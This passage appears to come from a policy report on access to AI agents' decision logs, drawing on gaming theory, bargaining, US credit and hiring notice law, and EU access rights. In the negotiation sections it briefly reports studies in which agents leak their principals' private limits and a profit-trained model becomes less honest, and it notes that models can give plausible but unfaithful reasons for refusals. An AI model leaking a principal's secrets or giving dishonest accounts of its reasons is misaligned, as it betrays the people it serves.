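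Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. If only the test counts, cheating earns more than studying. If both count equally, studying earns 4 points an hour and cheating 3, so even a student who cares only about grades will study. To match an hour of study dishonestly, the student would need two-thirds of an hour of cheating and two-thirds of an hour of copying, which is more than an hour. But if studying added only 1 point to each, the dishonest route would take two-thirds of an hour, and no weighting of the two grades could make studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any grading scheme that rewards higher marks can produce the effort the teacher wants, a simple weighted sum can too.

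The effect of disclosing a rule therefore depends on how good the rule is. An applicant who learns that a landlord cares about unpaid debts may pay them off, which is what the landlord wanted. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works.

Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, draw the line at whether the thing that the decision-maker wants to measure has changed. Someone who takes up exercise to impress a health insurer isn't gaming, but someone who straps a fitness tracker to the dog is. They sort gaming into four types:

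- Avoidance means staying out of the system's reach, as when a smuggler takes a road with no checkpoints.
- Altered conduct means changing behaviour that the system measures, without changing what it is meant to reveal.
- Altered input means giving false information, such as a false income on a tax return.
- Obfuscation means flooding the system with misleading cases.

In one of their examples, guidelines for American police on spotting drug couriers listed signs such as a keyring with a single key, fast-food bags and an air freshener. A courier who learns the list can tidy the car and add some keys. The police can't hide their reasons, because they have to document their grounds for most stops and searches, but they can rely more on signs that couriers can't easily change, such as the smell of the drugs. So an organisation that has to explain itself still has ways to resist gaming, though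 some of them cost money or intrude on innocent people.

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, go further and argue that decision-makers overstate the threat. They point out that Canadian banks disclose the factors in their mortgage assessments without obvious gaming, because income, employment and savings are hard to fake. In a later article, Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, list four conditions that must all hold before a disclosure seriously increases harmful gaming:

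1. The rule relies on a loose stand-in for what the decision-maker really wants to know.
2. The disclosure concerns something that people can change.
3. Changing it is worth the cost.
4. The change doesn't make them any more deserving.

Cofone and Strandburg also question the motives behind secrecy. A decision-maker who warns of gaming may be protecting an accurate rule or hiding a biased or careless one, and outsiders can't tell which. Cofone and Strandburg would start with error rates and the spread of outcomes across groups, which can be published without making the rule easier to game. If those figures looked bad, the decision-maker would have to explain them or disclose more. They explicitly apply this approach to AI agents. It would suit the letting company, but a landlord with one flat makes too few decisions to have a meaningful error rate.

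### Which log entries people can game

Log entries are most open to gaming when they reveal rules the agent will apply again. In the landlord's log, entry 1 records an income requirement of three times the rent. An applicant who earns $4,200 a month could read that and claim $4,350. This would work if the agent accepts the income applicants enter on a form, but it would be much harder if the screening company gets the figure from employers. The requirement is also easy to guess, and Cofone and Strandburg note that disclosing an obviously relevant factor teaches people little unless the disclosure includes the exact threshold.

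Reasoning text may be riskier to disclose than formal rules, because it can reveal preferences that nobody would have guessed. Suppose the agent had written that it favoured applicants who said they hoped to stay for years. The next applicant could say the same without meaning it. Economists call such statements "cheap talk", and they stop being informative once everyone makes them.

Most of the other log entries record past facts. An applicant cannot undo an eviction filing, change when the landlord tapped "approve", or unsend a letter. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that showing people their own input data will rarely create a serious threat of gaming and will probably make decisions more accurate. An applicant might falsely dispute a correct filing, but the screening company could check the filing against court records. The gaming objection is therefore weakest for entry 3, the screening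 report, which the applicant most needs to see.

Although a single past decision reveals little about the rule behind it, hundreds together may reveal the whole rule. A business that collected extracts from refused applicants could work out the letting company's scoring and sell advice on how to beat it. If the company keeps using the same rule, widespread access to individual records will eventually amount to publishing it, so the company should choose a rule it could defend in public.

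### What a buyer loses when the limit gets out

A counterparty who learns an agent's bargaining limit can profit from it without faking anything. Suppose a buyer's agent may pay up to 1,000 for a machine that costs the seller 700. Any price in between leaves both sides better off, and they have 300 to divide. The standard benchmark is the Nash bargaining solution, the price that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. At a price p, that product is (1,000 − p)(p − 700), which is greatest at p = 850, where each side gains 150.

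If the seller learns the buyer's limit before the deal and can credibly refuse to take less, it can charge 1,000, or just under. The buyer loses the 150 that an even split would have given. A less forceful seller who gets three-quarters of the gains would charge 925, and the buyer would lose 75. In general, if the seller's share is s, the buyer loses 300 × (s − ½) compared with an even split. The buyer loses out because the disclosure is one-sided. The Nash benchmark assumes that both sides know both figures, so a buyer who also learned the seller's cost would have a good argument for 850.

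If the log reveals the buyer's limit of 1,000 only after a binding deal at 850, the buyer loses nothing on that deal because the seller can't reopen the price. But if the same parties expect three more deals on the same terms, the buyer could lose up to 150 on each, or 450 in total. The expected loss is smaller if they may not deal again or the limit may change. With a 40% chance of one more deal and a 50% chance that the limit is still 1,000, it is at most 0.4 × 0.5 × 150, or 30. Delaying access therefore protects a one-off buyer almost completely, but a regular buyer needs the limit removed from the extract.

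Removing a private limit from a log takes some care. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a test of whether agents keep their principals' secrets, includes instructions for selling a used Honda for $15,000 with a private minimum of $12,000. An extract limited to actions would leave out the minimum, because it is in the instructions. But agents repeat such figures as they work, and in the landlord's log the $600 limit reappears in the reasoning text at entry 9. Messages can also reveal a private limit through response times and the size and pattern of concessions, as *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) describes. The plumber already has his own record of the exchange, so a copy of the messages would tell him little, but it could help a rival plumber who quotes for the next job.

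Results from tests with AI agents are less clear-cut than the theory. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had copies of the same model haggle over groceries in 80 trials per condition. When neither side knew the other's limit, sellers run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 47% of the available gains. When only the seller knew the buyer's limit, the seller's share fell to 29%. In the machine example, that would mean a price of roughly 790 instead of 840. Sellers did worse with the extra information in all five models tested. The informed agents opened with softer offers and conceded more, while the uninformed ones often opened with a price the other side could never have accepted.

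Relying on this as protection would be unwise. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model to maximise its profit from bargaining, and it became a stronger but less honest negotiator. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that the effect of disclosure varied widely. It scored each negotiation from 1 for an even split down to 0 for no deal (a price of 925 in the machine example would score 0.75). When both agents learned both figures, rather than only that a deal was possible, GPT-6 Sol's average rose from 0.71 to 0.83, but Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17. A buyer usually can't choose which model the other side uses, and the other side may not use a model at all. For a rule about disclosure before a deal, the full loss of 150 is the safer assumption.

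### Whether to keep a log at all

The deployer usually decides what to record, so we can no longer assume that the log exists and ask only who reads it. Suppose a log is worth 5 to the deployer, because it helps find faults and settle complaints, but adds 8 to what the deployer expects to pay in claims. Keeping it yields 5 − 8 = −3. If having no log costs the deployer M, going without yields −M, so the deployer keeps the log only if M is more than 3.

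The added liability of 8 depends partly on the access rules. It might reflect a 40% chance that an injured outsider obtains the log, multiplied by a payout of 20. If outsiders had no right to see the log and only a 10% chance of getting it some other way, the added liability would be 2, and the deployer would keep the log for its own purposes even without a penalty. A right of access without a duty to keep records could therefore leave outsiders with less evidence than before.

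The penalty for a missing log could be a fine, a lost contract or a court presuming the worst of a party that withholds evidence. If only one missing log in four is discovered, the expected fine is a quarter of the actual fine, so the fine has to exceed 12 to outweigh the net loss of 3.

A deployer can also keep only part of a log. Suppose the record of actions and outcomes is worth 4 and adds 2 in liability, while the record of approvals is worth 1 and adds 6. The totals are still 5 and 8. With a penalty of 4 for having no log, the deployer would keep something, but it would do best to keep the actions and drop the approvals, for a gain of 2. In the landlord's case, this would remove the record of the four-second approval, which is some of the best evidence that nobody checked the decision. To prevent this, the rule has to specify what the log must contain, and the penalty for leaving out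 the approvals has to be more than 5.

These figures will differ between deployers. A careful deployer may expect the log to clear it of blame, so that keeping records lowers its liability. Short retention periods benefit careless deployers most, and they can present them as a privacy measure. Much of the 8 would be compensation for people the agent harmed, so it isn't a loss to society as wasted effort is, but the deployer still counts it as a cost. Cofone and Strandburg see the same gap between private and public interests behind claims about gaming. Practitioners' reports on record-keeping are better evidence of how often deployers act on such a calculation than this model is.

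### Why silence may not give deployers away

A right of access might be unnecessary if deployers with good records show them voluntarily and everyone suspects those who don't. Economists call this process unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described a version of it in 1981.

In a simple example, four deployers have logs that outsiders would rate 100, 80, 60 and 40 if they could read them. If all four stay silent, outsiders assume each log would earn the average rating, 70. The deployer at 100 discloses its log to get a higher rating, which lowers the average of the other three to 60. The deployer at 80 then discloses for the same reason, which lowers the average to 50, so the deployer at 60 discloses too. Only the deployer at 40 is still silent, and outsiders can infer its rating.

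The argument holds only if disclosure costs little. If removing other people's data and having a lawyer check the result costs the equivalent of 15 rating points, the deployers rated 100 and 80 still gain by disclosing. The one rated 60 would gain only 10, so it stays silent alongside the one rated 40, and outsiders can't tell them apart. The argument would also fail if a deployer could secretly edit its log before showing it, because a good record would no longer prove anything.

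Outsiders must also know that there is a log to disclose. If many deployers keep no logs, one that is hiding a bad record can pass for one that has none. The neighbour who got the stray letter may not even know that an agent sent it, and so would have no reason to draw conclusions from the deployer's silence.

Finally, unravelling requires the deployer to care what outsiders think. The landlord loses nothing if a refused applicant assumes the worst, as long as somebody else wants the flat. Unravelling is more likely when the outsiders are businesses that can deal with someone else. A national plumbing chain could refuse to bargain with agents whose deployers won't show it the relevant records after a dispute, which would give deployers who wanted its services a reason to keep those records.

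## Adverse-action notices in credit and hiring

In an adverse-action notice, a business tells someone that it has refused them credit, work or insurance, and gives either its reasons or the source of the data behind the decision. The United States has required such notices since the 1970s. Landlords must also send one when they rely on a screening report. A landlord with several applicants for a flat has no commercial reason to show a refused applicant anything, so the applicant has to rely on a legal duty.

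Two federal statutes govern these notices. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 lets people who are denied credit or a job find and correct the data that counted against them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 entitles people to the reasons for a denial, but only in credit decisions. Neither statute entitles anyone to a copy of the decision-maker's own records.

### Tracing the data

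The FCRA regulates consumer reporting agencies, companies that assemble or evaluate information about people in order to supply reports to others. Credit bureaus are the best known, but the tenant-screening company in the landlord's case is one as well. The duties of the business that uses a report appear in the U.S. Code's *Requirements on users of consumer reports*, and they apply even if the report was only part of the reason for the refusal. The process runs as follows:

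1. The business tells the person about the refusal and names the reporting company. It adds that this company didn't make the decision and can't explain it.
2. If the business used a credit score, it discloses the score and the main factors that lowered it, usually no more than four.
3. The person has 60 days to ask the reporting company for a free copy of their file.
4. If they dispute something in the file, the company normally has 30 days to investigate. It must correct or delete anything that is inaccurate or that it can't verify.

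The landlord therefore broke the law by not mentioning the screening company in the refusal letter. A proper notice would have led the applicant to the contents of entry 3, including the stranger's eviction filing, without anyone opening the agent's log. So a statute from 1970 already gives the applicant a way to see the contents of the log entry they have the best claim to see, but it may be too late to help. The landlord can sign a lease with the rival while the screening company investigates, and doesn't have to reconsider if the company then corrects the report.

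Job applicants get earlier protection. An employer must tell them in a separate document that it wants a report, and get their permission. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026), a law firm's advice to employers, describes two further notices, one before the refusal and one after. The first includes a copy of the report, so the applicant can point out a mistake while the job is still open. The statute sets no fixed gap between the notices, but employers commonly wait five business days.

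### Getting the reasons

A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that a lender refusing credit can either give its specific reasons or tell the applicant of their right to ask for them. The applicant then has 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 more days to reply, so the reasons can arrive up to four months after the application.

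Regulation B, which implements ECOA, requires the lender to give specific principal reasons. Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022) notes that citing internal standards or a failing credit score isn't enough. The regulation sets no fixed number of reasons, but according to its official commentary, more than four are unlikely to help, so lenders usually treat four as the maximum.

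The commentary also suggests ways to choose the reasons when a lender scores applicants by adding up points. One is to compare the refused applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who barely passed. Suppose the pass mark is 100, and people who barely passed average 32 points for income, 25 for existing debts, 20 for length of credit history, 18 for payment record and 5 for time at their address. A refused applicant scores 30, 10, 8, 14 and 5 on the same factors, for a total of 67. The largest shortfalls are 15 points on debts and 12 on length of credit history, so those two reasons are listed first, followed by payment record and income.

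The applicant sees four short phrases and none of the numbers. Under Regulation B, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. This vagueness makes the scoring harder to game, but applicants also have more trouble spotting mistakes. For example, someone whose file wrongly shows two years of credit history instead of twelve will read "length of credit history" and may assume the lender wanted more than twelve.

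| What the refused person might want | FCRA notice and file | ECOA statement of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the company that supplied the data | Yes | No |
| The data itself | Yes, on request | No |
| Main reasons for the refusal | Only the factors behind a credit score | Yes, usually up to four |
| Weight of each factor | No | No |
| Pass mark | No | No |
| Data about other applicants | No | No |
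| Who approved the refusal, and how carefully | No | No |

People can be entitled to reasons for a refusal without having filled in a form. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, says in its commentary on Regulation B that a lender has refused an application if it tells someone it wouldn't approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy. This is true even if the person thought they were only asking a question. A bank's AI agent could easily do the same in a chat, and the bank would owe the person a notice even if no employee knew about the conversation.

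Businesses that borrow get less protection. When a lender refuses credit to a larger company, or a supplier refuses trade credit, the CFPB allows the notice to be oral and given within a "reasonable time". If a parts supplier's agent refused the plumber credit, he might get a phone call and would have to ask for written reasons.

Regulation B also addresses the incentive to keep no records by generally requiring lenders to keep consumer applications, and the recorded information they used to evaluate them, for 25 months after giving notice of the decision. If an agent assesses loans, this requirement plausibly covers the data it read. It is much less clear that it covers every tool call or the agent's reasoning text, because the drafters were thinking of paper files.

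### Lenders that can't explain their own algorithms

Some lenders now use models so complex that their own staff can't readily say why an applicant was turned down. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that these lenders must still give specific reasons. The CFPB rejected the defence that a technology is too complicated for the lender to understand. It recognised that lenders may use methods that estimate the reasons for a model's decision afterwards, but expected them to check that the estimates are accurate, and warned that this may not be possible with some models.

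The CFPB's Circular 2023-03 dealt with lenders that pick the nearest phrase from the regulation's sample form. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop, the CFPB says "purchasing history" is too vague a reason. The lender would probably have to describe the kind of business or goods that counted against the customer.

The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents on 12 May 2025, including circular 2022-03. A lender would need to confirm the status of circular 2023-03 separately. Either way, lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons, because the statute and Regulation B require it. Borrowers lost an official interpretation that a court might have found persuasive, and perhaps some confidence that the CFPB would enforce it.

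An agent built on a language model makes these duties harder to meet. It may not use a points system, so the lender can't compare where an applicant lost points. If the lender prompts the model for reasons for a refusal, the reasons it generates will be plausible but may not be the ones that changed the outcome. A better check is to rerun the case with one factor removed, such as a bankruptcy, and see whether the decision changes, preferably several times because the model's answers may vary. The lender can do this only if it has kept the original instructions and data.

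### The lawsuit against Eightfold AI

On 20 January 2026, two job applicants, Kistler and Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks candidates for large employers. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* alleges that Eightfold combines what applicants submit with data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, then predicts each person's "likelihood of success" in the job on a scale from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. They say that employers typically look only at the highest-ranked candidates and often discard the others before a human has read their applications.

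Erin Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. She applied for jobs at PayPal in December 2025 and didn't get an interview. The link she used to apply contained "eightfold.ai/careers", but the complaint alleges that she received no separate notice of a report, no copy of it and no chance to correct it.

Kistler and Bhaumik argue that the scores are consumer reports, so Eightfold and its customers should have followed the FCRA's hiring procedures. The National Law Review points out that they only have to prove that Eightfold supplied consumer reports without taking the required steps, not that the software was biased. Damages run from $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so the total could be large for a company that advertises data on more than a billion people.

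Eightfold denies the allegations. In its motion to dismiss, it describes itself as a maker of software that employers build into their own hiring systems for internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). It later told the court that it neither compiles dossiers from outside sources nor sells reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) takes a similar position and argues that legislatures should write new rules instead of letting courts stretch old ones to cover software.

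The dispute depends heavily on where the data comes from. A company that looks up applicants on outside websites and sends employers a rating does much the same work as a background-check firm. Software that only sorts the CVs an employer already holds is closer to a spreadsheet. The difficult case is software between these two, which scores a person's own CV with a model that learned from millions of other people's careers. In 2024, the CFPB issued guidance that favoured the applicants, suggesting that a company could count as a reporting agency if it drew on data from other employers or public sources to produce its scores. FindLaw reports that the CFPB rescinded that guidance in May 2025.

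The case has moved from a California state court to the federal court for the Northern District of California. *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (Akin, 2026) lists it as number 3:26-cv-1768. Eightfold filed its motion to dismiss in April and its reply brief in July. The question was still open on 1 October 2026, when *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) discussed what would follow if the court accepted the applicants' theory.

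Winning would help the applicants correct some errors more than others. An applicant can disprove a false employment date with a payslip. But Akin notes that the software allegedly labels people "team player" or "introvert", and according to the complaint it also predicts their future job titles. The FCRA's dispute process suits verifiable records, and it is hard to see what evidence would settle whether an applicant is an introvert.

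### How often people find and correct mistakes

The best evidence on what happens when people see their data comes from the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency. For its 2012 report to Congress on credit report accuracy, 1,001 people reviewed 2,968 of their reports with help from trained staff. Those who found errors that could affect their credit score filed disputes, and the researchers then obtained new reports and scores.

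| Result | People | Share of all 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed at least one potentially important error | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed afterwards | 206 | 21% |
| Had a change in their credit score | 129 | 13% |

Nearly four in five people who filed a dispute got their reports changed. About 5% of all participants had errors serious enough that correcting them could have moved them into a better risk category and perhaps got them a cheaper loan. This is strong evidence that people can find real mistakes when they see the data about them. It doesn't show how many refused applicants would find mistakes on their own, because the participants were volunteers and had help reviewing their reports. The 21% figure is also not exactly an error rate, since a bureau may delete a correct item that it can't verify in time.

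In 2015, the Commission followed up with 121 participants whose disputes hadn't fully succeeded. Thirty-seven now accepted that the information was right, while 84 still thought at least some of it was wrong. Half of the 84 planned to give up. Some were presumably mistaken, but the figures suggest that people with a genuine grievance may also stop after one rejection.

Most people never dispute anything in their credit report. In a 2012 review of the credit reporting system, the CFPB estimated that fewer than one in five people obtained a copy of their report each year. For people who do complain, the response can change without any change in the law. In a report published in January 2022, the CFPB found that the three national credit bureaus had granted relief in under 2% of the complaints it examined for 2021, down from nearly 25% in 2019. The bureaus blamed credit-repair companies that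 send complaints in bulk. That may well explain part of the drop, but the share of valid complaints seems unlikely to have fallen by more than nine-tenths in two years.

Seeing the data doesn't help much when the mistake is in the calculation. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) describes claims that a coding error at a credit reporting agency led it to send lenders incorrect scores for about three weeks in 2022. A borrower affected by such an error could check every loan and payment on file and find nothing wrong. They would need someone to recalculate the score or compare many people's scores before and after the fault. An AI agent could also mishandle data in ways that the data alone wouldn't reveal.

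Experiments on automated decisions have mostly measured whether people feel fairly treated rather than whether they challenge the right decisions. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) gave 267 participants a loan scenario. Explanations made people more likely to think they had been given fair information, and a way to contest the decision made the process seem fairer. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several forms of appeal against social media moderation decisions. None improved people's sense of fairness, accountability, trust or control compared with having no appeal.

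Neither result shows whether reasons help people contest wrong decisions more often or more accurately. A useful experiment would include decisions that the researchers know to be right or wrong, give some participants reasons and others both reasons and the underlying data, and count the challenges to each kind of decision. If reasons raised the challenge rate from 30% to 60% for right and wrong decisions alike, people would be challenging more decisions but would be no better at spotting errors. Reasons might even reduce justified challenges by making wrong refusals easier to accept.

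Disclosure duties also fail when businesses can decide for themselves that the duties don't apply. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits and give notice only when an automated hiring tool replaces or substantially assists a human decision. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. Some of the rest may not have used such tools, but outsiders couldn't tell. Mills reports that state auditors later criticised the city's enforcement for misrouted complaints and superficial reviews, and that the city began issuing real fines in 2026.

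### New duties in California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator has adopted notice duties that fit AI better than the federal ones, because they don't depend on a reporting agency. Its regulations on automated decision-making, which the state approved in September 2025, give businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply. They cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing and work. A business must tell people before it uses the technology on them and, if they ask, explain the technology's logic and how the business used the result in their case. It must also let them opt out, but one exception covers businesses that let people appeal to a qualified human who can overturn the decision.

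The rules apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To avoid them, a business needs a human who knows how to interpret the output, examines it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. Having an employee click "approve" is not enough, and the landlord's four-second approval in entry 6 would hardly meet that standard. But the rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds for revenue or use of personal data, so someone letting a single flat would normally not be covered. Trade secrets also remain protected.

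California's civil rights regulator separately requires employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. Holland & Hart's *California's AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect* notes that software vendors may count as an employer's agents under these anti-discrimination rules. The rules help an applicant's lawyer or an investigator more than an applicant who just wants to know why they were rejected.

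At the end of August 2026, California's legislature also passed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". Mills reports that it would ban employers from firing or disciplining workers based solely on an automated system. It would also entitle workers to a notice of the data used and a way to reach a human reviewer. Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto it. If he signed it, its duties would begin on 1 July 2027 and wouldn't cover people refused a job.

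Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further. It would have required businesses to explain the main reasons for an adverse decision about matters such as work, loans or housing, how far AI had contributed, and what data the AI had used. People could then have corrected wrong data and appealed, to a human if technically feasible. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that the AI company xAI challenged the Act in court and the US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side. On 27 April 2026, a judge suspended enforcement. A new law, SB 26-189, replaced the Act on 14 May, before the original duties took effect, so Coloradans have no current rights under the 2024 Act. The state began writing rules under the new law in August.

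### Where notices fit AI agents

Notices work best when one organisation makes one decision about a person who is waiting for an answer. They also reach people who don't know there is anything to ask for. In the landlord's case, the agent could fill in most of the notice from its record of the screening company it used.

But the FCRA's protections can stop applying when an agent does the research itself. Suppose the landlord's agent searched public court records for evictions instead of buying a report. It could make the same mistake about the same stranger, but there would probably be no consumer reporting agency involved. The applicant would then get no notice naming a source and no free copy, and no one would have to investigate a dispute. If agents make this kind of research cheap, applicants could lose their rights without any change in the law. The Eightfold case might limit that loss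 by deciding when a software company counts as a reporting agency, but it is unlikely to help much where a landlord runs a general-purpose agent on public websites.

Agents can also disadvantage someone without refusing them. An AI letting agent might answer one applicant a day later than others, offer a worse viewing time, ask for extra documents and quote a higher deposit. If the applicant gives up, there is no refusal to explain. Even in lending, ECOA doesn't generally require reasons if the lender offers worse terms and the borrower accepts them. A separate FCRA rule requires notices for some borrowers who get materially worse terms because of a credit report, so lawmakers can extend notices beyond refusals. But notices about every delay or follow-up question would overwhelm people. A regulator comparing the agent's logs for several hundred applicants would be far more likely to notice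 if it treated some groups worse.

People who never applied are even harder to reach. A recruiter's agent might look through 5,000 online profiles and write to the best 20. The other 4,980 haven't asked for anything, so a law based on applications doesn't cover them. The recruiter could notify them all, but most would gain little from learning that a stranger's software had passed them over, and the agent might have to collect their contact details to send the notices. The neighbour who got the stray letter never applied for anything either, and the plumber got the job, so neither would receive an adverse-action notice under any of these laws.

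The rental applicant would benefit most from a rule like the one in hiring, which requires a copy of the report before a refusal becomes final. If the landlord's agent had sent the screening report and waited five days, the applicant could have pointed out, while the flat was still available, that the eviction filing belonged to someone else. At $1,450 a month, leaving the flat empty for five more days would cost the landlord about $240. That is a lot for one letting, so a shorter wait might be fairer where an applicant can reply online.

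## Rights of access to personal data and to logs

American notice laws mostly apply when a business refuses someone. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since May 2018, lets people demand a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, even if they haven't applied for anything or suffered any harm. This is called a subject access request. The 4,980 people whose profiles a recruiter's agent read and passed over would get nothing under the American laws, but each could send the recruiter a subject access request if they learned who the recruiter was.

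The rental applicant could do the same if the landlord's flat were in the EU. How much of the agent's log they would get depends largely on the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. The court interprets EU law and leaves national courts to decide individual cases.

### What Article 15 requires

The duty falls on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use the data. Here that is the landlord. A controller has to confirm whether it holds data about the person asking and, if so, provide a copy. It must also state:

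- what it uses the data for;
- who has received the data or will receive it;
- how long it expects to keep the data, where it can say;
- where the data came from, if not from the person themselves;
- whether it made an automated decision and, if it did, "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.

Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Pankki S* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU noted that this includes opinions and assessments, and anything linked to a person by its content, purpose or effect. The sentence "The filing rules out the first" in the agent's reasoning text is very probably the applicant's personal data. The copy has to reproduce the data fully and faithfully, so a general description is not enough. If the data makes no sense alone, the controller may also have to supply the surrounding extract.

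The main limit on the right of access is that a copy of the data must not adversely affect other people's rights and freedoms, including trade secrets and intellectual property. A controller can't use this limit to withhold everything, and where possible it should share the data in a way that leaves those rights intact.

A controller normally has one month to reply to an access request, so the reply may come too late to help someone secure a flat, as may the result of a credit-file dispute in the United States.

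### A bank customer asks for the log

The closest precedent for reading an agent's log is the case of J.M., who was both an employee and a customer of Pankki S, a Finnish bank. In 2014 he learned that colleagues had opened his customer file several times during the last two months of 2013. The bank explained that someone with J.M.'s surname owed money to a customer whom J.M. advised. Its internal auditors had checked whether J.M. was the debtor, which could have been a conflict of interest, and had cleared him.

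The bank had dismissed J.M. by May 2018. Four days after the GDPR began to apply that month, he asked who had opened his file, when, and why. The bank explained the purpose but withheld the names. Finland's data protection regulator sided with the bank, reasoning that the log data concerned the employees who had opened the file rather than the customer.

The Court of Justice of the EU disagreed in part. It held that opening a file is itself a use of personal data, so J.M. was entitled to know the date and purpose of each look-up. The Court's reasoning applies well beyond banks, because a log shows how often and how intensively people consulted a file, which lets the person concerned check whether the stated purpose was the real one. The Court also held that the right covers look-ups from before May 2018 as long as the request came later.

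J.M. did not obtain the employees' names. Employees who act on their employer's instructions don't count as "recipients" of the data, and they have privacy rights of their own. A controller has to identify them only if the person whose data they consulted needs the names to exercise his or her rights effectively, and even then it must take the employees' rights into account. J.M. doubted the bank's explanation but didn't allege that his colleagues had acted without its authority. The Court said he could take his doubts to the regulator, which can demand any information it needs to examine a complaint.

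An AI agent has no privacy to protect, so the bank's reason for withholding names would not apply to look-ups by software. The applicant could find out when and why the agent pulled their screening report. If the agent runs on a software company's servers, that company has also received the data, and the landlord would plausibly have to name it. A person who approves the agent's decisions is in much the same position as the bank's employees.

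The ruling does not create a right to the log itself. The Court held that a copy of the information in a log *may* be necessary to give people the information they are entitled to under Article 15, so a controller can instead list the dates and purposes in a letter. The person then has to trust that the letter matches the log. The Court viewed records that contain nothing about an identifiable person as records the controller keeps for the regulator.

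### Automated decisions and trade secrets

People have further rights if a machine made the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the exception rests on a contract or on consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

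When companies split a decision between them, it can seem that none of them made it. A lender refused a loan to a German woman, OQ, after the credit-scoring company SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held on her, it told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that lenders made the decisions. But the lender had only the score and couldn't have explained how it was calculated.

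In its SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the EU (2023) closed this gap by treating the credit score itself as a decision when the lender draws strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The same reasoning could apply to chains of agents, so if one company's agent rates people and another company's agent turns down nearly everyone with a poor rating, the first company may have to provide the explanation.

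In its February 2025 judgment in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court set out what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too weak. When she asked why, she received information suggesting that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she needed the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor and the intervals that produced those values. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

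The Court instead held that CK could require a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, so a landlord who sent the applicant all eleven log entries without comment would not have explained the refusal. The Court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. The landlord could tell the applicant that, without the eviction filing, both candidates would have met the landlord's rules and the agent would have needed some other ground for choosing between them. The applicant still wouldn't know whether they would have got the flat, but they would know which fact to dispute.

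In CK's case, the Court held that a controller claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that EU law rules out an Austrian law that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Review by a regulator or court is a good model for the parts of an agent's log that are both sensitive and relevant, but it depends on somebody complaining and on a regulator having the time to read what it gets.

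### What the applicant would get from the landlord's log

Taken together, the rulings suggest roughly the following answer to a request from the rental applicant.

| Log entry | What the applicant could probably get |
|---|---|
| 1. Instructions | The income and eviction rules, if the refusal counts as automated, but not the repair budget |
| 2. Login to the screening site | The time and purpose of the look-up, but not the password |
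| 3. Report on the applicant | All of it, and the name of the screening company |
| 4. Report on the rival | Nothing |
| 5. Reasoning about both | The assessment of the applicant, if the landlord has a readable copy |
| 6. Four-second approval | Uncertain |
| 7. Letter sent to the neighbour | The text, and the fact that it went to someone else |
| 8. Letter sent to the applicant | A copy |
| 9 to 11. Dealings with the plumber | Nothing |

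For entry 7, Article 15 works better than a right to ask about a particular event, because the applicant doesn't need to know that a letter went astray. A general request obliges the landlord to say who has received the applicant's data, and the Court has held that this means the specific recipients. The neighbour is one of them. The landlord might withhold the neighbour's name, but should at least admit that the letter reached the wrong person.

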